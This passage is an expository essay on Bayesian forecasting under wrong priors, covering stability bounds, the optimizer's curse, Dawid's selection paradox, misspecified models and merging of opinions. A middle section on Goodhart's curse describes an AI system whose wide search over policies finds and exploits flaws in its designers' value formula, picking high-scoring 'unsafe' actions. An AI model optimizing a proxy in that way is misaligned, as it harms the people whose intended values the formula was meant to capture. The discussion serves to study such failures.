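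The cause is that Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation. The company gave a flag a probability of only 2%, and dividing by 2% magnifies a small disagreement about how common ore is. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves a limit for two agents who interpret the evidence in the same way but have different priors. An observation can multiply the distance between their probabilities by at most 2/Z, where Z is the probability one of them gave the observation in advance. (For continuous measurements, Z is a similar average.) In the mining example, the limit is a distance of 0.9, and the actual distance is 0.41. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds that also involve dividing by Z. They conclude that a rarer observation not only can but in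 general will make the result more sensitive to the prior.

More data therefore doesn't always bring two agents closer in total variation, because any long and detailed set of observations is improbable in advance. In an extreme example from Sprungk, one agent's prior differs from the other's only by giving zero probability to a tiny region that contains the truth. The initial distance between the agents can be arbitrarily small, but it approaches 1 as data accumulate. A large distance can still correspond to a small error in forecast values. The total variation distance between probabilities concentrated at 3.00 and at 3.01 is also 1, although forecasting 3.01 when the value is 3.00 is a very small error.

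*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) gives an example in which a tiny change to a model can greatly change its forecast after an observation. Two models of a measurement between 0 and 1 are nearly identical, and under both the expected value starts at about 1/2. In one of them, the measurement can fall in a tiny gap around 1/2 only if a hidden parameter is above 0.999. If the measurement is then exactly 1/2, an agent using that model must conclude that the parameter is above 0.999, which moves its expected value close to 1. A similar gap can move the expected value close to 0. Nobody would build such a model by accident, because the gap has to be exactly where the measurement falls. But the example shows that a model close to the truth in total variation is not guaranteed to give good forecasts after every observation.

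Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a weaker guarantee. If only the prior is wrong, updating at most doubles the distance between the agent's beliefs and the correct ones, averaged over the evidence that actually occurs. For values between 0 and H, the agent's forecasts then differ from the correct ones by at most 2 × H × TV on average, where TV is the distance before updating. For the mining company, this limit is 0.18 and the actual average error is 0.045, because only about 1% of sites get a flag. But if the company drills only at flagged sites, its forecasts for those sites will be off by 4.1 on average.

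### When the prior also changes the agent's choices

A wrong prior can also reduce an agent's rewards by leading it to choose badly. Simchowitz and colleagues study an agent that uses Thompson sampling to choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, seeing the reward of each option it picks. In each round, the agent draws one possible set of average rewards at random according to its current probabilities, then picks the option with the highest average in that set.

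If the options' average rewards never differ by more than B, then over N rounds an agent with a wrong prior earns at most 2 × N² × TV × B less in expected total reward than one with the right prior. One factor of N arises because the two agents have another chance to choose differently in each round. The other arises because, once they do, they see different evidence and may keep choosing differently in every remaining round.

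With TV = 0.01, B = 1 and 10 rounds, the bound is 2, while the largest possible loss is 10. From 50 rounds on, the bound is at least as large as the largest possible loss, so it is only useful for short tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that no general bound can be much better, because when there are far more options than rounds, some pairs of priors lead to a loss of about a quarter of the bound. The bound also does not apply to every way of choosing. An agent that picks a particular option whenever there is any chance that it is the best could change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in its prior.

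The bound limits lost reward, not forecast error. An agent that overvalues every option by the same amount makes bad forecasts but loses no reward by its choices. An agent can also lose reward even if its prior means are right. In simulations with six options, Simchowitz and colleagues found that agents that used earlier tasks to estimate only the average rewards earned much less than those that also estimated how the rewards vary together.

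### Simulated patients

In practice, a moderately wrong prior may do little harm. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, tested Bayesian models that predict a patient's risk from characteristics such as age and blood pressure. Each characteristic has a coefficient that sets how much it raises or lowers the predicted risk. In one set of simulations, they invented the patients, so they knew the true risks. They drew the true coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve and matches none of the four priors they tested.

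Sadatsafavi and Riley ran 4,500 simulations across 81 designs, which combined three levels each of sample size, model size, number of characteristics that truly matter and frequency of the outcome. In each run, they compared the Bayesian forecast, which averages over all plausible coefficients, with a "plug-in" forecast, which uses only the best estimate of each coefficient.

In the smallest samples, averaging moved the ratio of observed to predicted cases about 0.05 further below 1, so the Bayesian forecasts were slightly too high overall. It also moved the calibration slope closer to 1 by a similar amount. The agent's 95% intervals for a patient's risk contained the true risk, or the closest the model could come to it, between 91.7% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the prior and the sample size. These are averages over many runs, and the share in a single run typically differed by 6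 to 13 percentage points.

The ratio was lowest for a prior that pulls every risk towards 50%, though the median was still above 0.9. The true outcome rates were between 5% and 30%, so this prior resembles that of the third agent in the table, whose prior mean is too high. The other priors were centred correctly, because they treat positive and negative coefficients as equally likely and the true coefficients averaged zero. The results are therefore reassuring mainly about priors with the wrong shape or spread. The study also did not compare right priors with wrong ones, so its results can't separate the effect of a wrong prior from the effect of averaging.

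Sadatsafavi and Riley advise modellers not to fixate on the ratio of observed to predicted cases, since a forecast that is slightly biased overall can still lead to better decisions about individual patients. They found such gains in a second set of 1,500 simulations, based on the records of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. With one of the priors and a low threshold for treatment, Bayesian forecasts from 250 patients were as useful as plug-in forecasts from about 327. But the ratio would matter to a hospital that plans its beds from the total number of predicted cases.

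The prior can affect an individual patient's forecast more than these averages suggest. Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted their models to 500 of the heart attack patients, of whom 27 had died, and then predicted the risk for "Sam", a 61-year-old. The Bayesian forecast was 3.6% with a prior that treats all coefficient values as equally plausible and 4.8% with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. If doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 4%, Sam gets treatment only with the bell-curve prior.

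## Does choosing the highest-valued option make the forecasts too high?

An agent usually picks the project, site or drug with the highest expected value. That option may rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high. The chosen option will tend to be worth less than the agent expects if the forecasts allow too little for such overestimates, and more if they allow too much.

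### Three worthless options

Decision analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option then tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and the errors in the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The expected disappointment, which is the average of the chosen option's estimate minus its realized value, is therefore 0.85. It is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten.

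A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that, whatever the options' true values, the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

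The curse can occur even when the errors are correlated, but shared errors weaken it. Suppose two plans for an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. If that guess is the only source of error and affects both estimates equally, picking the higher estimate does not favour overestimates, so the expected disappointment is zero.

The curse also weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options whose true values were −Δ, 0 and Δ. An error in the simulation made the published disappointments too small, and their *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives the correct figures.

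| Gap between options (Δ) | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Nearly two thirds of the curse remains when the options are one standard deviation apart. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the wrong figures, which imply that it has mostly gone by that point.

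### Smith and Winkler's remedy

Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates as evidence about the options' true values. The decision-maker combines a prior for those values with a description of how noisy the estimates are, then ranks the options by their expected values given all the estimates. A Bayesian agent already does this, because its forecasts are those expected values.

Under the agent's own prior, the expected disappointment is then exactly zero. Let X be the evidence about all the options, and let k be the option with the highest forecast. Once the agent knows X, both k and its forecast V_k are fixed, so

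E_P[V_k − U_k | X] = V_k − E_P[U_k | X] = 0.

Averaging over X gives zero again. The earlier proof for a single forecast also works for an option picked using the evidence. By the agent's own prior, the choice doesn't make the forecast too high on average, for the same reason that Dawid's checker could choose his test days by looking at the forecasts. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that, by the same prior, an agent can't expect to do better by ranking the options on the raw estimates, because option k has the highest expected value by definition, whatever the evidence.

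However, the proof works for any prior, even that of Kadane's forecaster, who was sure of rain on odd-numbered days. In the example of three worthless options, an agent that knew they were all worth 0 would forecast 0 for each and never be disappointed. An agent that expected values to vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would halve every estimate. Its highest forecast would average 0.42, and so would its disappointment, although by its own prior it expects none. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out, this proof too uses the agent's prior both to make the forecasts and to grade them.

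The same essay discusses a puzzle about very wide priors. An agent with such a prior hardly shrinks its estimates, so it behaves almost like someone who takes them at face value, yet only the agent is free of the curse. This is possible because a wide prior implies that the options differ so much that noise seldom matters. Let e_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.85 for three draws. If the true values have a spread of s_T and the noise is σ, the winner's raw estimate is too high by e_n σ²/√(s_T² + σ²) on average. For three options and σ = 1, this is 0.85 if the options are all alike but only about 0.08 if s_T is 10. The risk of overestimating therefore depends on how much the options really vary, and it is the same for both decision-makers, who differ only in what they expect.

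One can also avoid the curse without a prior by choosing with one set of estimates and forecasting with a second, independent set. The second set played no part in the choice, so if its errors average zero for every option, they average zero for the chosen one. However, the choice is worse because it uses only part of the evidence. Suppose there are ten options, with s_T = 1 and σ = 1 when all the evidence is used together. Choosing on all of the evidence yields an option worth 1.09 above the average, compared with 0.89 when choosing on half of it.

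### Dawid's selection paradox

Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian's probabilities for a quantity already take all the data into account, so they are the same whether someone picked that quantity in advance or because it looked best. Many statisticians find this consequence of Smith and Winkler's remedy hard to accept. Frequentist methods do require a correction for the selection.

In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's*, Senn (2008) simulated ten drugs at a time. Their true effects had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the measurements had a noise variance of 4, so the right forecast was a fifth of the measured effect. He picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The line relating true to measured effects had a slope of 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the highest-measured ones. A drug with a given measurement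 therefore had about the same true effect on average, whether it was picked at random or for having the highest measurement.

As in Senn's blood pressure example, an agent with such a prior is already certain of the whole distribution of drug effects, so the other nine results can't add anything.

He then drops this certainty by using a hierarchical prior, in which the ten drugs belong to a chemical class whose average effect is also unknown. The other nine results now matter because they are evidence about the class. In one of his examples, the noise variance is half the prior variance, the best drug has a measured effect of 3, and the others average 1. The simple prior gives a forecast of 2 however many drugs there are. With ten drugs, Senn's formula gives about 1.73 if three quarters of the prior variance is between classes, because a measurement of 3 is then out of line with the rest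 of the class. If only a quarter is between classes, the forecast is about 2.12, because the others' average of 1 is evidence that the class is fairly good.

Even here, the fact that the drug came first doesn't affect the forecast, because any drug that measured 3 while nine others averaged 1 would get the same one. The mistake is to forecast from the winner's result alone. In *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, Lu and Deng (2016) calculated the size of that mistake for one of Senn's examples, which has ten drugs, a noise variance of 4 and half the prior variance between classes. Someone who sees only that the winner measured 3.25 forecasts 0.65, but winners with that measurement have an average true effect of 0.40. Ignoring the other drugs can also make the forecast too low, which happens when the drugs' measurement errors are more strongly correlated than their true effects.

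Selection also matters when an agent doesn't know about it. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn imagines taking 200 measurements of one treatment, splitting them into ten samples of 20 and reporting only the highest average. If the treatment has no effect and each average has a standard error of 1, the reported figure will average about 1.54. An agent with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1 that treats 1.54 as the average of a single, unselected sample will forecast 0.77. An agent that knows how the figure was chosen conditions on "the highest of ten averages was 1.54", which is much weaker evidence that the treatment works, so ordinary updating corrects for the selection.

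Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction for experiments at Meta. If the company tests many different product changes and launches those that do well, the Bayesian estimates for the launched changes need no adjustment, provided the prior matches the real distribution of effects. The estimates do need adjustment if the company tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a similar contrast by Mandel and Rinott for experiments that are analysed only if they produce at least two successes. Selection changes the inference if the probability of success is the same in every experiment, but not if each experiment draws a new probability from the prior.

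### Stopping a trial early

Stopping a medical trial as soon as the results look good is a subtler form of selection. On the usual Bayesian view, looking at the data early requires no correction either. Kristensen and Parner (2025) question this in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, using a small simulated trial. Investigator A always takes ten measurements. Investigator B stops after five if their average exceeds 1. The true effect is 2, but the first five measurements average 0.77, so B continues and both end up with the same ten measurements, which average 0.88. With a prior mean of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 2, both forecast 0.89.

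Kristensen and Parner then suppose that thresholds are related to effects, so that an investigator like B typically sets the threshold about 0.5 below the true effect. If five measurements fall short of such a threshold, they are probably low by chance, so B's forecast rises to 1.62 while A's stays at 0.89. If thresholds are unrelated to effects, the two forecasts are equal again.

The figure of 1.62 comes from averaging over all the thresholds that B might have used. But B knows that the threshold was 1, and conditioning on that gives a forecast of about 1.48. The decision to continue then adds no information, because it follows from the threshold and the first five measurements. So the forecast changes because the threshold is evidence about the effect. If an investigator set the threshold himself, his prior should already include whatever knowledge he used to set it. The example is a good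 reason to check that it does, but it doesn't show that looking early requires a separate correction.

### The best of n options

In a comment published with Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that when people choose what to study by optimizing over the data, the sensitivity of their conclusions to the prior can be "enormously inflated". We can calculate the increase using the normal model from the previous section. Suppose the true values of n options are independent draws from a bell curve with mean m_T and standard deviation s_T, and each signal has the same noise σ.

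1. The signals vary with a standard deviation of √(s_T² + σ²), so the highest of them averages X* = m_T + e_n √(s_T² + σ²).
2. The agent's forecast for that option averages w_P X* + (1 − w_P) m_P.
3. The option is really worth w_T X* + (1 − w_T) m_T on average.

Subtracting the third line from the second gives the expected disappointment under T:

E_T[V_k − U_k] = (1 − w_P)(m_P − m_T) + (w_P − w_T) e_n √(s_T² + σ²).

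The term with the two means is the average error over all options, which the agent would make even if it chose at random. It doesn't grow with the number of options, n. The other term is the effect of choosing the highest-valued option. It is zero if the agent gives the signals the right weight, and otherwise it grows with n.

One agent in the earlier table has the right prior mean but expects values to vary twice as much as they do (s_P = 2, s_T = σ = 1). Its forecasts are unbiased on average across all options, but too high on average for the options it picks.

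| Number of options | e_n | Forecast for the chosen option | Average worth | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.67 | 2.29 | 1.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.50 | 3.44 | 2.06 |

An agent that expects too little variation gets a pleasant surprise instead. With s_P = 0.5 and ten options, the chosen one is worth 0.65 more than forecast. So choosing the highest forecast doesn't by itself make forecasts too high. It magnifies whatever error the agent makes in weighing its evidence. (Eric Van den Steen's model of overoptimism relies on a similar selection, with differences between people's priors in place of noise.)

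In the table, the option the agent chooses is always worth five eighths of its forecast. When the agent searches more widely, it finds a better option, although the disappointment is also larger. The agent is therefore right to search more widely, and its only mistake is to overestimate what it will get.

A hierarchical prior would help here as well. The agent's prior implies that signals have a standard deviation of 2.24, but the actual figure is 1.41, and the difference is easy to see with 1,000 options. An agent that was unsure of the spread would learn it from the signals and shrink its forecasts to match.

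### When the choice itself goes wrong

If all the signals are equally noisy and the agent has the same prior for every option, the highest signal gets the highest forecast whatever that prior is. The agent therefore chooses the same option as someone who knows T. In a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman emphasizes that the curse is overestimating what the decisions are worth, not making bad decisions.

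When some signals are noisier than others, a wrong prior can also lead to the wrong choice. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the website LessWrong, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as containing 50 coins. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these labels is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

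Bayesian updating doesn't automatically prevent this. The noise on the nine labels has a standard deviation of about 8.2, and treating it as a bell curve gives a good approximation. Suppose two agents have priors for those boxes that are correctly centred on 45. An agent with a prior standard deviation of 5 forecasts about 49 coins for the box marked 60 and takes the exact box. An agent with a prior standard deviation of 10 forecasts about 54 and takes the box marked 60, which is the wrong choice. The choice changes at a prior standard deviation of about 5.8. Both agents are coherent, and both expect no disappointment.

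### Searching through very many policies

Instead of ten boxes, an AI system might compare an enormous number of policies, which are complete plans for what to do in each situation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the danger he sees in this. It combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If designers write a formula for how good an outcome is and get it slightly wrong, a powerful search for high scores will tend to find the policies that the formula overrates. Yudkowsky accepts that Smith and Winkler's remedy works with a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of the noise, but he expects a wide enough search to find the flaws in an imperfect prior or noise estimate too.

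How bad this gets depends on the errors. When values and errors both follow bell curves, the chosen policy keeps improving as the search widens, as in the table. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this improvement can fail when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If the errors are independent of the true values and the values have sufficiently lighter tails, selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back down to that of an option chosen at random, because an extreme score is then almost always the result of an extreme error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. It finds that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but constructs a case with heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimization does harm.

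An agent's beliefs about the errors in its estimates can affect its forecasts. Suppose that 1,000 options have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the agent knows this. The noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, except for about ten options, where it is 20. Nobody can tell which options these are.

- An agent that assumes a noise of 1 throughout picks the highest estimate, which is typically around 30. It forecasts about 15 and gets less than 0.1 on average.
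- An agent that knows that 1% of the estimates are this noisy distrusts an estimate of 30. The estimates it likes best are those near 4.5, which are worth about 2.
- An agent that allows for such noise but thinks it affects only one option in a million also distrusts an estimate of 30. But it values an option with an estimate of 7 at about 3.45, when such options are really worth about 0.04.

All three agents have exactly the right prior for the values. The third even considers the right kind of error, but it underestimates how common it is, and the options it values most highly include those for which this underestimate matters most.

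The 2023 *AISC team report*, from a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, works through several toy examples of this kind. In one, each error comes from a bell curve whose width is random. As the score increases, the expected true value rises at first, then falls back towards the overall average, so the best choice has a moderate score. In another, which the team calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value goes up and down several times as the score increases. An agent with the right beliefs about values and errors handles all these cases by choosing the option with the highest expected value instead of the one with the highest score.

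The team doubts that a real agent would have such beliefs. It simulated "safe" actions, whose scores track their true values, and "unsafe" actions, whose scores barely track them. An agent that can't tell the two apart tends to choose unsafe actions with extreme scores. The team calls this a second level of Goodhart's law, because an expected value computed from approximate beliefs is only a proxy for the right one. The agent could add beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are, but those would be approximate too.

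A model can pass ordinary checks and still overstate the value of the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that predicts how well treatments work. The model is accurate and calibrated, past treatments were assigned at random, and separate data are used to choose a treatment and to evaluate it. Even so, the treatment that looks best has no benefit, while its predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large. The model is wrong only about treatments that are rare in the data, so its average error is small, but choosing the highest prediction selects one of those treatments. The model is calibrated only for the mix of cases in the data, and optimizing changes that mix. Splitting the data doesn't help here because the second estimate's errors don't average zero for the chosen treatment.

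### Armstrong and Demski on modelled uncertainty

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that an AI system can avoid Goodhart's law if it treats its designers' formula as evidence about what they want and models their uncertainty correctly, including their overconfidence. In his example, a robot has to cross a room full of objects without crushing the ones people value. People first tell it that one object in twelve is valuable. After some breakages they say one in nine, and later one in six. The robot notices that they keep revising the figure upward, so it raises its own estimate to one in three, which is correct, and takes a more careful route.

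Abram Demski, another AI researcher, replied in 2019 with *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He had once made a similar claim, at least about the disappointment that comes from selecting on noise, but had changed his mind. In his view, Bayesian reasoning removes only the disappointment that the agent's own prior can predict. A guarantee about the world would need something more, such as realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, or a learning method that guarantees calibration. Demski considers realizability unrealistic because an agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any set of hypotheses it can hold. A learning method that guarantees calibration would stop the agent from accepting the kinds of estimates that had repeatedly proved too high, but it would give little protection against extreme options unlike any the agent had met before.

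Demski also argues that realizability might not be enough when the uncertainty is about what is valuable. Suppose an agent gives the true account of value a probability of 0.4 and rival accounts a combined 0.6, and plans score from 0 to 1 on every account. A plan that scores 0 on the true account and 1 on the rivals has an expected score of 0.6, while a plan that scores 1 on the true account and 0.3 on the rivals has only 0.58. The agent therefore picks the first plan, which has the lowest possible score on the true account. Only a probability above one half guarantees that the true account has any influence, though Demski notes that plausible accounts will usually agree about a lot.

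Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability and gave three answers:

- He defines the correct preferences as the output of a procedure that the designers specify. If the set of hypotheses is large enough to include every possible output, it includes the right one by definition.
- The designers don't have to foresee every problem. They need a specification that will recognize a problem as one if it comes up.
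- The threshold of one half assumes that value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing some key ingredient would be a disaster, even an account with a low probability can protect it.

The last answer's arithmetic is sound, since a 10% chance of losing 100 outweighs a 90% chance of gaining 10. But the agent has to know how large the loss would be, and its prior can get that wrong too. The answer about definitions has a similar weakness. It ensures that the procedure's output is among the hypotheses, but if the procedure doesn't capture what people want, a wide search can exploit the difference, and being certain of the output won't reveal it. Demski agreed that building in more information of this kind would reduce the problem, but he wasn't sure it could remove it. He expected methods that don't assume the truth is among the hypotheses to give a more robust design.

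## Will experience bring the forecasts into line with the world?

Armstrong's approach and most of the theorems about learning need realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. When this holds, the agent's forecasts of what it observes will approach the true probabilities, however bad they are at first. When it doesn't, the agent can become certain of a false hypothesis. In either case, the agent may never learn the value of the options it avoids.

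### When opinions merge

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, two observers with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data will come to agree about the future. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out the theorem. To apply it to calibration, let P be the agent's prior and T the true distribution. The condition is then that any event the agent gives probability zero also has true probability zero. If this holds, the total variation distance between the agent's and the true probabilities for the whole future, both given the data so far, falls to zero with T-probability one as data accumulate.

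The proof divides the probability that T gave to the data so far by the probability that the agent gave them. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by the observation's true probability divided by the agent's forecast of it. Under the condition, the ratio settles at a finite positive number. Roughly, this requires the multipliers to approach 1, so the forecasts approach the true probabilities.

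Kadane's forecaster, who is sure of rain on odd days, violates the condition once an odd day is dry. But sensible priors can violate it too. Suppose a coin comes up heads exactly 65% of the time, and an agent starts with a smooth prior over all possible biases. The agent gives probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 65% heads, just as a dart has probability zero of hitting an exact point. The merging theorem doesn't cover this agent, as QuantEcon warns.

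A different theorem, about smooth priors, shows that the agent's forecasts still converge. In QuantEcon's simulation of this coin, one agent initially gives heads a probability of 11% and another gives it 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by just over one percentage point. The total variation distance between their forecasts is still 0.23, because it also covers events on which they disagree, such as the share of heads over the next million tosses exceeding 64%.

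### A limit on the total error

The merging theorem gives no idea of how long learning takes, but a stronger assumption does. Suppose the agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible record of yes-or-no outcomes, and the true one has prior weight w. The agent's probability for a record is the average of the hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the agent's belief in each, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls a Bayes mixture. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter uses this setup to derive a limit on the agent's total error.

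1. The true hypothesis contributes w × T(x) to the agent's probability for a record x, and no other hypothesis contributes less than zero. So P(x) ≥ w × T(x).
2. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln(T(x)/P(x)) ≤ ln(1/w) for every record, however long.
3. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, each given the earlier ones. The logarithm therefore splits into a sum with one term per forecast. If the true probability of "yes" is p and the agent's forecast is f, the expected value of the term is p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)). This is the relative entropy, a measure of how badly f fits outcomes that really have probability p. It is zero only if f equals p.
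4. The relative entropy is always at least 2(p − f)².

Adding up over all forecasts, with p_t and f_t for the true probability and the forecast on occasion t, gives

E_T[(p_1 − f_1)² + (p_2 − f_2)² + …] ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the limit on the expected total squared error is about 6.9. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such errors is at most 693, however long the record. Halving the weight raises this maximum by only about 35. For projects worth 10 or 0, an error of 0.1 in the probability puts the value forecast off by 1.

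If the true hypothesis is deterministic, the agent can give the actual outcome a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times. Each time it does, P(x) falls by at least half, and P(x) can't fall below 2⁻²⁰.

These are strong guarantees for so little prior belief, but they don't limit *when* the errors occur. If the true hypothesis agrees with one that has more prior weight for the first 10,000 days, the agent can make all its errors after that. Errors of the same size also count equally, although one of them may affect the only decision that matters. And the true hypothesis's prior weight may be far smaller than one in a million. Hutter argues for a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. If describing the world takes a million bits, the limit on the number of errors of 0.1 or more is about 35 million.

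With a smooth prior over a continuous range, such as the possible biases of a coin, no single hypothesis has positive weight. Hutter shows that, under some regularity conditions, the limit on total error then grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasts, so the average error goes to zero.

### When no hypothesis is true

Realizability fails for any agent smaller than the world it models, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) also points out, but a nearly true hypothesis may be good enough. Hutter shows that if the total relative entropy between the truth and some hypothesis of weight w never exceeds c, the bound on the squared errors becomes ½(ln(1/w) + c). If the hypothesis is off by the same amount every time, the total relative entropy grows forever and there is no such bound.

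Suppose an agent forecasts whether a machine's next part will pass inspection. It considers only two pass rates possible, 0.6 and 0.9, and gives them equal probability. The real rate is 0.7. After 100 parts, of which 70 pass, the odds in favour of 0.6 are over 500,000 to 1. The agent's forecast then stays at about 0.6, which is 10 percentage points too low. If a part that passes is worth 10 and one that fails is worth nothing, the agent values the next part at about 6, while the average part is worth 7.

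Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where belief ends up in such cases. As Jin (2026) states the result in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, belief concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit the data, meaning those with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. In the example, the relative entropy is 0.022 for a rate of 0.6 and 0.154 for a rate of 0.9, so 0.6 fits better.

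The best-fitting hypothesis isn't always the one that gives the smallest forecast error. If the real rate were 0.76, a forecast of 0.9 would be off by 0.14 and a forecast of 0.6 by 0.16, but the agent would still settle on 0.6. Failures are four times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.9, while successes are only one and a half times as probable under 0.9 as under 0.6, so each failure moves the odds much further than each success. At a real rate of about 0.774, the two effects cancel on average, and the agent swings forever between near certainty of 0.6 and near certainty of 0.9. Berk had already shown by example that belief need not converge when the model is wrong.

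More data can't correct this agent's forecasts. A count of 7,000 successes in 10,000 parts is about 20 standard deviations above what a rate of 0.6 predicts. The agent still favors 0.6, because Bayes' rule only compares its hypotheses with each other, and 0.9 fits even worse. If the agent had given a rate of 0.7 a prior probability of even one in a million, that hypothesis would typically have become more probable than 0.6 after about 610 parts.

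### A check that is too crude to find the error

A forecaster with a false model can still look well calibrated. In the article where he proved that coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated, Dawid also considered when they actually will be. If the forecaster's model contains the true distribution, and his prior leaves out no part of the model, then under weak conditions his forecasts will be calibrated. Dawid's example of what can otherwise go wrong is a forecaster who treats rain on different days as independent, with an unknown but constant probability. The weather is really a Markov chain, in which tomorrow's chance of rain depends on whether it rains today.

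Suppose it rains on 80% of days after a rainy day and on 20% of days after a dry one, so that it rains on half of all days. The forecaster learns only the overall rate, so his forecasts approach 50%. He passes the usual check because it rains on half of the days when his forecast is near 50%. But he fails a check limited to days after rain, when he still forecasts about 50% and it rains 80% of the time.

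The crude check is no use to an organizer who gains 10 from an outdoor concert on a dry day and loses 10 on a wet one. By the forecaster's probabilities, a concert's expected value is about 0 every day, but it is actually 6 after a dry day and −6 after a wet one. The forecaster would learn this difference if his prior gave some weight to Markov chains, but as long as he assumes independence, he has no reason to treat the days differently.

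### Wrong beliefs about sources of information

Agents often learn from ratings, advisers or instruments whose biases they have to judge. *Learning Source Biases* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows that one wrong belief about a familiar source can spoil what an agent learns about all the others. In the main example, a manager predicts the productivity of minority employees. He is certain, sometimes wrongly, about the biases of his familiar sources, and he learns the biases of unfamiliar sources by comparing them with the familiar ones.

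Suppose productivity varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a senior rater's scores are productivity plus noise with the same standard deviation. The rater is unbiased, but the manager is certain that the scores are 1 point too high. The correct prediction of productivity is half the score. The manager subtracts 1 before halving, so his predictions are 0.5 too low.

The manager then brings in a new rater, also impartial and equally noisy, whose bias he has to learn. The senior rater's scores average 0, but the manager expects them to average 1. He attributes half of the shortfall to the rater's random errors and half to the employees, so he concludes that the employees have averaged −0.5. Since the new rater's scores also average 0, he decides that they are 0.5 too generous. To predict from both scores, he corrects each for its supposed bias and gives each a weight of a third.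 The prediction is too low by (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, the same error as before.

He and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of unfamiliar sources. Even a source that measured productivity almost perfectly would leave the error at 0.5, because the manager would "correct" it too. If the manager also has to learn how noisy the sources are, the error shrinks somewhat, because the mismatch makes them look noisier than they are and he relies on them less. To eliminate the error, he would have to allow for the possibility that he is wrong about the senior rater.

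### Options the agent does not try

A buyer finds out only about the goods he buys, whereas a weather forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of his forecast. Suppose a firm knows that supplier A's deliveries are worth 5 each. Supplier B's are worth either 10 each or nothing, and the firm gives 10 a probability of 0.4, so it values a delivery from B at 4. If it always picks the supplier with the higher forecast, it will buy from A forever and its forecast for B will stay at 4. If B's deliveries are in fact worth 10, the firm misses out on 5 every time, even though one of its hypotheses is true and every forecast it can check is correct. The limit of ½ ln(1/w) doesn't rule this out, because it covers only forecasts whose outcomes the agent sees.

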